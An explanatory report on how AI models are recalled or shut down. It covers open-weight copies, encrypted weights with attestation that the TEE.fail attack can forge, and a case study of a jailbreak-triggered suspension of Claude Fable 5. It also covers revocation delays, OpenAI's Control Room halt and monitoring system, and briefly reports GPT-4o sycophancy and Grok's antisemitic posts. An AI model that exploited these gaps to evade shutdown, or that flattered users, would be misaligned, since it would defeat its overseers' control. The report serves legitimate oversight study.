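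Users on Google's developer forum later reported, in *Gemma 3 API not working*, that the API returned a "not found" error for Gemma 3, although Gemma 4 still worked. One user asked for the older models to remain available. Anyone who had saved the weights could keep running Gemma 3 without Google's permission or help.

### Fine-tuned versions and models trained on outputs

Customers often fine-tune a model for their own work, and a recall may not reach the fine-tuned versions. Fine-tuning can produce a complete new set of weights or a small add-on file, called an adapter, that works only with the original weights. When the provider holds everything on its servers, it can switch off both kinds along with the base model, as OpenAI does when it retires a base model. On Bedrock, AWS would have to do this, since it holds the developer's training software and the software for running the model.

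The original developer loses this control once others can download the model's weights. IT之家's *谷歌开源端侧模型家族 Gemma 总下载量破 10 亿次，派生超 10 万个变体* (2026) reports that, by Google's count, developers had published more than 100,000 variants of Gemma in two years. Variants that include a full set of weights run without the original file. Adapters need that file, but their users will normally have saved a copy.

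Shutting down a model does not affect other models trained on its outputs. In this kind of training, called distillation, a developer collects answers from one model and trains a second model to imitate them. The second model has its own weights and never contacts the first. For example, the Chinese company DeepSeek made its R1-Distill models by training smaller models from other companies on text generated by its R1 model. The distilled models would keep working if DeepSeek recalled R1. They might have inherited only some of R1's dangerous abilities, so someone would have to test them before deciding whether to recall them too.

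A license can require users to delete copies that the developer cannot switch off. Google's *Gemma Terms of Use*, which cover versions before Gemma 4, count a model as a derivative of Gemma if someone trained it on Gemma's outputs to make it perform similarly, though the outputs themselves are not derivatives. If Google terminates the agreement, the user must delete every copy of Gemma and its derivatives. Google also reserves the right to restrict use "remotely or otherwise" when it reasonably believes that someone is violating the terms.

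These terms are a weak basis for a safety recall. Google may terminate the agreement only if the user has breached it, so someone who has followed the rules can keep a model that Google has since found to be dangerous. If a user has broken the rules, Google would still have to find out who has the copy and might then have to sue. It could not shut off the copy remotely, because a weights file has no built-in connection to Google. The right to restrict use remotely is therefore useful mainly where Google or a cooperative company runs the service.

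### Encrypted weights and expiring licences

A developer can try to keep the ability to remotely switch off a copy on someone else's machine by combining encryption, a hardware check and a licence that expires. Suppose a hospital wants to run Calder 3 in its own data centre, and Calder wants to be able to recall it.

Calder first encrypts the weights it sends to the hospital, so a thief who steals the disk cannot use them without the key. But the chips need the decrypted weights to run the model, because methods for computing directly on encrypted data are far too slow for a large language model. The hospital's machine must therefore have the key at some point, and Calder has to prevent the hospital from using it to make an unprotected copy.

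Calder therefore sends the key only to hardware that passes a check called remote attestation. It works as follows:

1. The hospital's processor sets aside a protected area of memory that the machine's owner should not be able to read, and loads Calder's software there.
2. Calder's server sends the processor a random number.
3. The processor computes a digital fingerprint of the loaded software and signs it, together with the random number, using a secret that the chipmaker built into the hardware.
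4. Calder's server checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the approved software. The random number shows that the report is new and not a recording of an earlier one.
5. If everything matches, the server sends the decryption key in a form that only the protected area can open.

This check works only if the chipmaker is trustworthy, the approved software has no flaw that leaks the weights, and the hospital cannot extract secrets from a machine in its own building. The last condition is the most doubtful. In October 2025, academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that used less than $1,000 of equipment to extract attestation secrets from servers with Intel and AMD processors. An attacker with such a secret can forge a report that an unprotected machine is protected. Calder's server would accept the report and send the key, and the attacker could save the weights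 unencrypted.

Calder can recall the model by no longer renewing customers' licences. Calder's software shuts down and erases the key unless it receives a signed renewal before the licence runs out. If a licence lasts T days and customers' renewal dates are evenly spread, their copies will run for an average of T/2 days after Calder stops issuing renewals, and for T days at most. With a 30-day licence, the average is 15 days.

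A one-day licence would cut the average to 12 hours, but a day-long failure of Calder's licence server would then stop the model in every hospital. Short licences are impractical at air-gapped sites, where somebody would have to carry in each renewal by hand. The software also needs a clock that the hospital cannot turn back, and it has to detect attempts to restore the machine to an earlier state. Otherwise, an expired licence could become valid again.

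This works only as long as nobody obtains an unprotected copy. If someone extracted one, Calder would permanently lose control of that copy and every copy made from it. By contrast, a hosted provider that finds a forgotten route to its model can still close that route.

The parts are ordinary commercial technology. Intel, AMD and Nvidia sell hardware with protected memory and attestation, and business software has used expiring licences for decades. Google offers Gemini for use in customers' own data centres, on Nvidia hardware that can protect the model while it runs. But protection against copying is only part of a recall switch, and no developer appears to have publicly described using all the parts together to recall a frontier model. Putting such a switch on open-weight models would conflict with the reason people choose them, which is to run and modify them on whatever hardware they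 like.

### The cloud company's switch

The cloud company can sometimes stop a model when its developer or customer does not. A developer might dispute the danger, fail to respond or go out of business, as the maker of the Moxie robots did. The cloud company could then remove the model from its marketplace, close an account or stop the rented machines. It can also cut off only some services. In September 2025, after The Guardian reported that a unit of Israel's defence ministry used Microsoft's cloud for mass surveillance of Palestinians, Microsoft disabled some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services but kept other services for the ministry running.

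Some researchers want to give this power a formal role in regulation. Ansari cites a proposal by Heim and colleagues that companies renting out computing power should help secure AI systems, keep records, verify claims and enforce rules. Egan and Heim propose requiring these companies to check the identity of customers who develop advanced AI. Such checks suit the training of large models, because a few identifiable customers book many machines for long periods. Ansari notes that the use of a finished model is harder to supervise because it involves huge numbers of small requests, many of them from other programs.

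A cloud company also may not know which models its customers are running. AWS knows which models run on Bedrock because it operates them, but a customer who rents an ordinary server can install any software, including a downloaded model under a different name. AWS has a guide for customers who want to block their staff from using DeepSeek's models, in which it warns that the controls do not cover imported models or models run directly on rented servers. AWS would face a similar problem if it tried to find every copy of a recalled model. Protected memory would make the search harder, because it can hide the model from the cloud company as well as from the customer.

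If Microsoft stopped all the machines behind Azure-hosted Claude to disable one model, it would also cut off everything else running on them. Blocking requests for that model would be safer, if Microsoft could separate them from the rest. Cloud companies also have financial reasons to hesitate. Amazon and Google are major investors in Anthropic, and both earn money when customers use its models.

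Some models can run without the cloud. Ansari cites Alexander's argument that capable open-weight models make control through computing providers partly obsolete, because people can run them in so many places. The smaller Gemma models can run on a laptop or a phone. Once the file is on the device, its owner can use the model offline, without an account that Google or any cloud company could close.

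## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026

Only Anthropic and its cloud partners ran Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic never offered for download. When the US government restricted both models on 12 June 2026, customers everywhere lost access within hours.

### From the launch to Amazon's warning

Anthropic had released the models three days earlier, on Tuesday 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both products share one underlying model and differ in their safeguards. Fable 5, the version for general use, had the strongest safeguards Anthropic had ever applied. Mythos 5 had fewer, and only approved members of Project Glasswing, a programme in which selected organisations look for flaws in their own software before attackers find them, could use it. On launch day Anthropic offered Fable 5 through its own API and through Amazon,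 Google and Microsoft.

The safeguards existed because the underlying model is very good at hacking. According to The Hacker News, Anthropic's security researchers reported shortly before the suspension that a Mythos-class model could turn a newly disclosed software flaw into a working attack in hours, and sometimes minutes, rather than the weeks it used to take.

Anthropic had told officials about the launch several times in advance and they had not objected, according to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*. Agencies within the Commerce Department, which later restricted the models, had tested Fable and approved it only days before the launch, according to a Financial Times report carried in The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models*.

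Researchers at Amazon, which had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, then found a jailbreak that got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities its safeguards should have kept it from discussing. Amazon told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). The officials urged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day, adding that the hacking abilities of all the leading models worried him, not only Anthropic's. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, Axios reports.

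### Friday 12 June

Officials spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model, one of them told Axios. The rest of the day went as follows, in US Eastern Time:

- 1:00 p.m. The government calls Anthropic and gives it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat". This comes from an Anthropic source quoted by Axios.
- 5:21 p.m. Anthropic receives the written directive, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).
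- 8:50 p.m. (00:50 UTC on 13 June). Anthropic announces the suspension on its status page. A monitoring site kept a copy, IsDown's *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026).
- 9:01 p.m. Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI, can still use Fable 5 in the Claude app and in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.
- 9:26 p.m. AWS tells its customers that Anthropic has asked it to revoke access to both models, according to the copy of the notice in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026).
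- 9:59 p.m. Willison's requests to Fable 5 through the API begin to fail.

Axios also reports that users lost access at about 10 p.m. If the company source is right about the call, the 90 minutes ended at 2:30 p.m., and both models were still running when the letter arrived almost three hours later. Willison's first failed request came 4 hours and 38 minutes after the letter.

Anthropic's status notice said the company had suspended access, but Willison could still use Fable 5 through the API for another 69 minutes. His script sent the model a one-word greeting about once a minute. The model answered the greeting sent at 9:57 p.m., and the next one, sent a minute later, failed. His log covers only one account, so other customers may have lost access earlier or later.

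He received a 404 ("not found") error with a message that Fable 5 was not available, a recommendation to use Claude Opus 4.8, and a link to Anthropic's statement. That fits Anthropic removing the model's name from its routing, not revoking a key.

### Why an order about foreign nationals cut off everyone

In a letter to Anthropic, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required the company to get government approval before making Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5 available to anyone abroad or to any foreign national, and he warned of civil and criminal penalties, according to Herrera and Nolan, who cite Bloomberg News's copy of the letter. The restriction covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including those on Anthropic's staff, but Lutnick did not tell the company to shut the models down for Americans. The restriction rested on a "deemed export" standard, under which giving a foreign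 national access counts as exporting the model. Critics doubt that export law covers a model people only use over the internet.

Anthropic said it cut off everyone because the order took effect immediately and it had no reliable way to verify users' nationality in real time. With several months' notice, it could perhaps have asked subscribers for passports, and if it had already been able to check nationality, it could have complied that evening by blocking only foreign users.

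Blocking access by region would not have stopped a French engineer working in Boston from using the model, though the order covered such a person too. For products built on Fable 5, Anthropic would have had to rely on its business customers to check their users' nationality. Anthropic knew which organisations were approved to use Mythos 5, but not necessarily which of their employees were foreign.

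Albergotti (2026) wrote in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* that Anthropic "chose" to remove the models completely. That is literally correct, since the order did not restrict American users. But Anthropic had no means of identifying its foreign users and would have risked prosecution for each one it missed. Disabling the models for everyone was the only way it could be sure of complying that night.

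### Partner platforms and running sessions

Anthropic needed Amazon's help to suspend the models on Bedrock. AWS told customers that Anthropic wanted access revoked "for all users in all regions" and that other models, including Opus 4.8, were unaffected. The notice gives the time of the announcement, 9:26 p.m., but not when AWS finished revoking access.

Products built on Anthropic's models also lost Fable 5. GitHub had only begun rolling it out in Copilot that week, so some customers had probably never seen it in their menus before it was removed. Vercel suspended Fable 5 for all users of its gateway and told them in *Claude Fable 5 access suspended on AI Gateway* that it did not know "if or when" the model would return.

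GitLab, which runs a software development platform, still offered Fable 5 to its users after the model had stopped working. According to GitLab's *Duo* (2026), the company's record of the incident, everyone who selected Fable 5 in its AI chat on GitLab.com got an error. The failed requests kept error rates high until GitLab's engineers released a fix that removed the model from the product. Users then had to choose another model by hand. A company that resells access to a model therefore has to remove it from its own product when the developer cuts off access, and until then its customers see what looks like a fault.

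Anthropic did not switch these customers to Opus 4.8 automatically, because its fallback covers only classifier refusals. Once Fable 5 was gone, Willison's script got no answer from any model.

The effect on a task in progress depended on how it used the model. GitHub had advertised Fable 5 for long programming jobs that it could carry out largely on its own. In such a job, the software sends a new request for each step, so a session in progress would have failed at its first step after the cut unless the software could switch to another model. Work already saved in the user's files would have survived. Willison's requests took only a few seconds each, so they cannot show whether Anthropic let longer answers already under way at 9:59 p.m. finish.

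### Errors on Opus 4.8 that evening

Anthropic reported elevated errors on Opus 4.8 at 10:03 p.m., four minutes after Willison lost access to Fable 5. It declared the problem resolved at 10:11 p.m., according to IsDown's *Elevated errors on Claude Opus 4.8* (2026). Anthropic had just told Fable 5 users to move to Opus 4.8, so a sudden rush of requests could have overloaded it.

Only the timing supports this. Anthropic's notices gave no cause, and Opus 4.8 had similar errors the week before, when Fable 5 had not yet been released. Anthropic's *Elevated errors on Claude Opus 4.8* (2026) records 43 minutes of errors on 6 June, and a second notice with the same title records 22 minutes on 8 June. Both incidents lasted longer than the one on the night of the suspension.

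More errors followed while Fable 5 was suspended. On 16 June the error rate on all of Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus models reached about 10%, according to Pulsetic's *Elevated errors across many models* (2026), and a week later The Next Web's *Claude’s latest wobble lands in a worse week* (2026) reported another round of errors across several models. Neither traced the errors to people who had switched from Fable 5. Hourly counts of requests to Opus 4.8 before and after the suspension could settle whether displaced traffic was the cause. On present evidence, that is only a reasonable guess about the errors of 12 June.

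### Two accounts of the trigger

David Sacks, who co-chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, gave the administration's side in a post on 13 June, summarised in Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). By Sacks's account, a partner trusted by both Anthropic and the government found a way around the barrier between Fable 5 and the full hacking abilities of Mythos. The administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Sacks said Amodei refused and the administration issued the order "reluctantly". He accused Anthropic, which presents itself as putting safety first, of prioritising its consumer product over safety.

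A source familiar with the government's thinking made a similar complaint to Axios, saying Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness". The source said the company could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access instead of dismissing the finding as isolated.

In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic said that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. The company said it had reviewed what it believed was the underlying report and found that the technique had exposed a small number of minor vulnerabilities, which were already known and which other public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic called the finding "narrow" and objected that it should not be cause for recalling a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". It argued that this standard would prevent every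 leading developer from releasing new models, because every safeguard in the industry has weaknesses of this kind.

The two sides also disagree about how much warning Anthropic got. A source familiar with the company told Herrera and Nolan that the government had never before indicated that it considered Fable a national security threat, but officials describe hours of discussion before the order. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico report that Bessent told Amodei on one of several calls that he was making a bad decision. Both accounts could be partly true if officials discussed the jailbreak in the early conversations and first mentioned a national security threat at 1 p.m.

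Sacks's allegation that Anthropic refused to act is well supported when it comes to taking Fable 5 offline, since the company could have done so on Friday afternoon but kept the model running until after the letter came. Security experts told the Financial Times that fixing a problem of this type takes weeks of research and that new jailbreaks may appear afterwards, so withdrawal was Anthropic's only real option under a 90-minute deadline. Amodei would have had to withdraw a product over a flaw that his company considered trivial.

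### Suspicions about China

Albergotti reported, citing one unnamed person familiar with the matter, that the White House acted partly because it suspected that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. If so, the group might have used the model for attacks or trained a copy on its answers. Albergotti could not establish which organisation was involved, how it had got in, or how the White House knew. Anthropic replied that officials had not raised Chinese access in their conversations about the jailbreak and the export controls.

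Later retellings merged the two concerns. Nolan writes that Semafor reported the group had already used Amazon's jailbreak. Albergotti's Semafor article contains no such claim and concerns access to Mythos itself.

An earlier dispute concerned who could use Mythos. The administration had approved a list of 111 organisations for access to the version that Anthropic launched in April, and Anthropic then added about 50 more, according to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan summarise. One of the additions was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said it had quickly cut off a global telecommunications firm when the government asked, several weeks before the Fable launch. Other news reports named SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it to China. The Post also reported that the National Security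 Agency had pushed for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

If that is right, Amazon's finding may have given officials an opportunity to take a step some of them already wanted. It would also help explain why the government responded to a reported jailbreak with a rule against foreign users. Such a rule would not stop an American from using the jailbreak, but it does address a fear that the model will reach China. However, a US official told the Financial Times that patching the jailbreak could end the dispute, which would make little sense if Chinese access had been the main concern.

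Some critics suspected retaliation for Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Sacks denied any connection. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the suspicion harder to dismiss when he wrote in a post about the episode that every passing day proved his department right to have thrown Anthropic out. The order also did not cover OpenAI's models, although the Financial Times reported that they had shown comparable capabilities. An administration official told Axios that no other model had reached the level of Mythos.

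### Anthropic's test of the finding

Over the next two weeks, Anthropic examined Amazon's report with Amazon and the government. On 30 June, Anthropic gave a fuller account than it had on the night of the suspension. It disclosed that in one case Fable 5 had identified a vulnerability and also written code to show how someone could exploit it.

Anthropic then gave the same problems to other models and found that many less capable ones, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. It tried eight models on the single exploit demonstration, and all eight reproduced it, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and much older model. Anthropic concluded that the technique had exposed no ability unique to Mythos and had produced only routine defensive work.

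Anthropic ran the test itself and had a strong interest in this result. But it named the models, and it had already shown Amazon's report to an outside expert, Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents, and that the researchers had asked the sort of questions that software defenders ask every day.

The test is good evidence that Amazon's demonstration gave an attacker nothing new. It is weaker evidence about the jailbreak itself, because a technique that works on an easy problem might also work on a hard one that only a Mythos-class model can solve. Anthropic says the technique did not extend to such problems. Sacks considered any way around the safeguards serious because of the model behind them. The two sides could accept every result in the test and still disagree, because Anthropic judged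 the jailbreak by what someone had done with it, while the administration considered the most dangerous thing it might lead to.

### How the models came back

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday 14 June. By Tuesday the talks had ended without a deal, according to Herrera and Nolan. Press reports at the time said officials were insisting on safeguards nobody could get around, which many security experts consider impossible. On Thursday 18 June Politico reported that the two sides were working on an agreement to restore the models and develop a shared way to judge future jailbreaks.

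Mythos 5 came back first, after the government approved its return to a set of US organisations on 26 June. It had fewer safeguards than Fable 5, but the government could approve its users by name, which it could not do with the public. On the evening of 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models. Lutnick wrote that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, as quoted in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*.

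Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide on its own API and apps on 1 July, after an absence of more than 18 days. It did not need to check anyone's nationality because the government had dropped the controls entirely. Anthropic had not yet restored access on AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry, and promised only to do so "as quickly as possible". GitHub's *Claude Fable 5 experiencing degraded performance* (2026) records errors on the model on 16 July, so Copilot users had it back by then. When the controls ended, Anthropic was still negotiating wider access to Mythos 5 for its other partners in the United States and abroad.

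Before the return, Anthropic trained a new safety classifier to recognise the technique in Amazon's report. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, someone who tried 100 times would have about a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Anthropic says that whatever gets through is not detailed enough to help an attacker. The 99% figure applies only to this technique and does not show how well the classifier would handle a jailbreak that nobody has reported yet.

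The new classifier adds protection but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming and debugging. Anthropic designed Fable 5 to block some requests that are probably harmless, and it calls this zone a safety margin. In Anthropic's view, every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by the end of June entered this margin but did not reach truly dangerous material.

When the new classifier blocks a request, the request goes to Opus 4.8, one of the eight models that reproduced the exploit demonstration. On Anthropic's own evidence, someone who repeated Amazon's request might still get much the same help from this weaker model. The repair restored the barrier around Fable 5, as the government had asked, but probably did little to reduce the help available to attackers.

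Anthropic also promised to give government evaluators earlier access to its most capable future models and their safeguards, to tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks, and to provide staff and computing power for joint research. It presented these commitments as voluntary. Some of them extend work it was already doing with the government before June, so it is hard to tell how much of this resulted from the suspension.

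### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

Anthropic blamed part of the confusion on the lack of any agreed way to describe how bad a jailbreak is. Together with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, it began drafting a scale with four criteria:

- Capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond what other available tools, including weaker AI models, already offer.
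- Breadth: how many different kinds of attack the same technique helps with.
- Ease of weaponisation: how little skill and effort an attacker needs to turn the jailbreak into a real attack. One that works on the first try scores high.
- Discoverability: how easily someone can get hold of the technique. One that is already circulating online scores high.

The first two criteria measure what an attacker gains, and the other two measure how soon the jailbreak could cause trouble. In the most severe cases, such as a jailbreak that attackers are already using to cripple power grids or banks, Anthropic promises to start deploying countermeasures as soon as it confirms the severity. It also announced a team to monitor jailbreak reports around the clock and a programme for outside researchers to submit them.

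If Anthropic's account is accurate, Amazon's finding would score low on capability gain, because weaker models could do the same, and low on breadth. It might score higher on ease, since Anthropic had told officials that the jailbreak was relatively simple. The administration would presumably have scored it high on capability gain, on the theory that the jailbreak gave access to Mythos's full capabilities. With a shared scale, the two sides would at least have seen that they disagreed about capability gain.

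A jailbreak's score for capability gain will also fall as rival models improve, even though the jailbreak still gives an attacker the same help. The draft Anthropic published on 30 June has no rule for combining the four scores and does not specify how high a score must be before a developer should suspend a model. Two parties could therefore agree on all four scores and still disagree about whether to suspend the model.

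## How long a shutdown takes

Claude Fable 5 had been available for about three days when the US government ordered Anthropic to restrict it. Anthropic announced the suspension about three and a half hours after the order. If people had misused the model at a steady pace since its launch, about 95% of the misuse would have come before the order. A useful measure of how long a recall takes therefore runs from the first harmful answer to the last, including the time before the order.

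### Four parts of the delay

The time between those two answers has four parts:

- Detection time runs from the first harmful answer until someone who can respond learns of the problem.
- Decision time runs from then until someone with the authority to do so orders the cut.
- Execution time runs from the order until the provider has carried it out and new requests normally fail.
- Residual access is any use that continues after that, for example because some servers have not yet registered the change.

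Together they give an estimate of the total exposure:

harmful outputs = rate × (detection time + decision time + execution time) + outputs during residual access

The rate is the average number of harmful answers per hour while the service is open, and the three times are in hours. The last term is a count because usually only some customers keep residual access, and it ends at a different moment for each.

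Suppose the marketing firm that misused Calder 3 was producing 20 fraudulent investment offers an hour. Calder noticed after 48 hours, took 5 hours to decide and needed half an hour to suspend the account. It overlooked a queue of requests for 100 more offers, which the model wrote that night. The firm therefore got 20 × 53.5 + 100 = 1,170 offers. Suspending the account instantly would have prevented 10 of them and clearing the queue would have prevented 100, but noticing a day earlier would have prevented 480.

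The estimate treats all harmful answers as equally bad, which is reasonable for fraud or spam. But with a pathogen, a single set of working instructions could cause most of the harm, so the shutdown would have to come before that answer to prevent it.

### Applying the estimate to June 2026

By the times that Anthropic and IsDown give, 3 hours and 29 minutes passed between the written directive and the status notice. If the three days from the launch to the notice count as 72 hours, a faster response at different points would have saved the following:

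| Change | Time saved | Share of the 72 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic cuts access 35 seconds after the letter | 3 h 28 min | 4.8% |
| Anthropic meets the 2:30 p.m. deadline that officials gave by phone | 6 h 20 min | 8.8% |
| Amazon reports its jailbreak a day earlier, and everything else follows a day earlier | 24 h | 33% |

These shares apply to any steady rate of misuse. The rate may have been zero, in which case a faster shutdown would have prevented no misuse. Anthropic wrote on 12 June that nobody had told it of a worrying jailbreak of Fable 5 that had led to a harmful result.

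Misuse can grow, however, as a jailbreak circulates online and gains users. If its use had doubled every 12 hours from the launch, the last three and a half hours would have contained about 19% of all the harmful answers. The share also depends on when the misuse began. If it had begun only on Thursday evening, when Axios' sources say Amazon called officials, the exposure would have lasted about 26 hours, with about 13% of it after the letter.

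Anthropic probably spent some of the time after the letter deciding what to do, and better software would not have shortened that part. It had to work out that it could comply only by cutting off everyone. Its accounts do not give the exact time when someone told engineers to go ahead.

### What keeps running after the cut

Willison could still use Fable 5 for 69 minutes after the status notice. If Anthropic had already carried out the order when it posted the notice, those minutes were residual access. If it posted the notice first and then removed the model from one group of servers after another, they were execution time. The total exposure is the same in both cases, as long as those minutes are counted only once.

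Cached permissions are a common cause of residual access. A large service runs on many servers, and checking a central database for every request would be slow, so each server keeps a temporary copy of recent decisions, called a cache. If each decision is kept for 60 seconds, a server that approved a key just before the provider revoked it can keep accepting that key for another minute.

Some credentials are tokens with an expiry time written into them. A server can verify the provider's digital signature on such a token without checking whether the customer still has an account. A one-hour token issued a minute before the provider cuts off access therefore works for another 59 minutes, unless the servers also check a list of cancelled tokens. This delay matters most when a provider bans one customer, because removing a whole model, as Anthropic did, makes it unavailable even to customers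 with valid tokens.

Removing the name may not stop work that has already begun. Hosted models usually stream their answers, sending the text to the customer a few words at a time. If the server checks permission only when a request arrives, it will finish any answers in progress, and a long one may take several minutes. The provider can avoid this delay by closing the open connections, but customers will then be left with incomplete answers.

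Batch jobs can last much longer. OpenAI and Anthropic both offer a discount to customers who submit a large set of requests and can wait up to 24 hours for the answers. If the provider checks permission only at submission, a batch submitted in the morning may still run that evening, after the model has become unavailable for new requests. The provider has to cancel queued batches separately.

An agent may have started programs that keep running after its model is cut off. If it has written a script that sends 10,000 emails overnight and set it running on a customer's server, cutting off the model will not stop the emails. The customer, or whoever runs the server, has to stop the script. The estimate above excludes such later effects because it counts only the model's answers.

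### Measured delays at Google and Amazon

Large cloud companies differ widely in how quickly they revoke access, and a single company's delays can range from seconds to hours. The figures below are for individual credentials and permissions, not for the removal of a model:

| Change | Time until it takes effect |
|---|---|
| Deleting an AWS access key | about 4 seconds |
| Deleting a Google service account key, which identifies a program | about 5 seconds |
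| Deleting a Gemini key in Google's newer format | about 1 minute |
| Changing an access policy on Google Cloud | typically 2 minutes, potentially 7 or longer |
| Deleting a standard Google API key | median about 16 minutes, at most 23 |
| Changing a group's membership on Google Cloud | several minutes, potentially hours |

The figures for standard Google keys come from tests by the security firm Aikido Security. According to Help Net Security's *Deleted Google API keys keep working for up to 23 minutes* (2026), the researchers created a key, deleted it, and sent several requests a second until valid responses had stopped for some minutes. They ran ten trials over two days and made spot checks a few weeks later to rule out a temporary network problem. Ten trials are enough to show the delay is real, but the longest possible delay could well exceed 23 minutes.

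Hackread's *Deleted Google API Keys Remain Active up to 23 Minutes, Study Finds* gives the shorter times for Google's other keys. Aikido Security cites the AWS figure from earlier work by the researcher Eduard Agavriloae. The times for policies and groups come from Google Cloud's *Access change propagation* and an older version of that page.

Aikido attributes the delay to a design called eventual consistency, in which a change spreads gradually across a company's servers. This keeps a worldwide service fast, and the lag usually goes unnoticed. Google at first closed Aikido's report because it considered the delay a known property of the system. Enterprise DNA (2026) reports that by 22 May 2026 Google had reopened the report and given it the highest internal priority, so the delay may be shorter now. Google's service account keys already stopped working within seconds, which suggests that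 a company of its size can revoke credentials quickly when it builds the system to do so.

Google Cloud also warns that removing someone from a group generally takes longer to take effect than adding them. If a provider controls access to a dangerous model through a list of approved users, removing users from the list might therefore be one of the slowest ways to cut off access in an emergency. Removing the model itself could be quicker, though it would cut off everyone on the list.

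### Where the time went in five public cases

In several well-known withdrawals, the model or feature was public for between 16 hours and four days:

| Case | Time from launch or faulty update to the cut | Longest part |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's Tay, March 2016 | about 16 hours | detection or decision |
| Meta's Galactica, November 2022 | about three days | probably decision |
| OpenAI's GPT-4o update, April 2025 | about four days, including the rollback | detection |
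| xAI's Grok on X, July 2025 | about 16 hours | probably detection |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | about three days | detection |

Tay was a chatbot that posted on Twitter and learned from the people who talked to it. Users soon got it to post racist messages. In an apology two days after the launch, Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack that exploited a weakness it had overlooked, but did not say when its staff noticed the problem. Stopping a bot from posting to a single account should take minutes, so Microsoft must have spent nearly all of the 16 hours before the shutdown noticing the problem and deciding what to do. About a week later, Microsoft accidentally switched Tay back on during testing, and it briefly posted again. Providers therefore need to make sure that access stays cut off after a shutdown.

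Galactica was a language model for scientific writing. Soon after Meta opened a public demonstration, scientists began publishing examples of the model's invented facts and references, so Meta hardly needed its own monitoring to find them. Taking down a demonstration website is also quick. Deciding to do so was therefore the most likely cause of most of the delay, although Meta did not publish a timeline that would confirm this. Meta paused only the demonstration. Researchers could still download the model's weights, so their residual access had no end date.

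OpenAI published a much more detailed account of its GPT-4o update, which had made the model sycophantic (too quick to flatter users and agree with them). OpenAI released the update on Friday 25 April 2025. By Sunday, its staff had concluded from early usage that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation, to reduce the problem quickly. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable.

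Detection took the longest, about two days. A few expert testers had told OpenAI before the release that the model seemed slightly off, but the company went ahead because its formal evaluations and a trial with users looked good. None of the evaluations that could block a release tested for sycophancy. Execution was also unusually slow, because replacing a model that hundreds of millions of people are using takes more care than refusing their requests. A provider that wants to avoid interrupting service may therefore have to leave its customers exposed to the faulty model for longer. The quick change to the system prompt was a sensible way to limit the harm in the meantime.

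In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler in replies to users on the social network X. xAI later explained that a faulty update to the bot's software, separate from the underlying model, had gone live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July and stayed active for 16 hours. The company noticed the replies the next morning and disabled the bot on X that afternoon. If "morning" means between 6 a.m. and noon, xAI took 7 to 13 hours to detect the problem and another 3 to 9 to decide to disable the bot and do so. Staff watching the bot overnight could have removed much of the delay.

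For Fable 5, about two days passed between the launch and Amazon's call to officials, and the written order came nearly a day after that. Calling the first two days "detection" favors the officials' view, since Anthropic considers what Amazon found trivial. The cases are too few, and their timelines too incomplete, to give a reliable average, but execution does not appear to have been the longest part of any of them.

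### OpenAI's 35-second halt

OpenAI's Control Room system stops a research job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The article summarises *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published on 18 November 2026. OpenAI had announced Control Room earlier that month.

It works much like the revocation of a credential. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) describes the steps:

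1. A monitoring model reads the reasoning and actions of the model under training. If it finds a possible problem, it either raises an alert or pauses the job, depending on the risk.
2. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's identification number to Control Room, which marks the job as terminated.
3. The next time the job asks a model for output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission, and refuses.

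The 35-second delay comes from a cache of permissions, the same mechanism that can keep a revoked key working. OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero. The check happens where the model runs, so it works even if a researcher's own program has no stop function. If Control Room fails, or someone turns it off or tampers with it, the servers refuse every request that depends on it until it is restored. This "fail closed" design removes an easy way to bypass the switch, but also means a fault in Control Room can halt OpenAI's frontier research.

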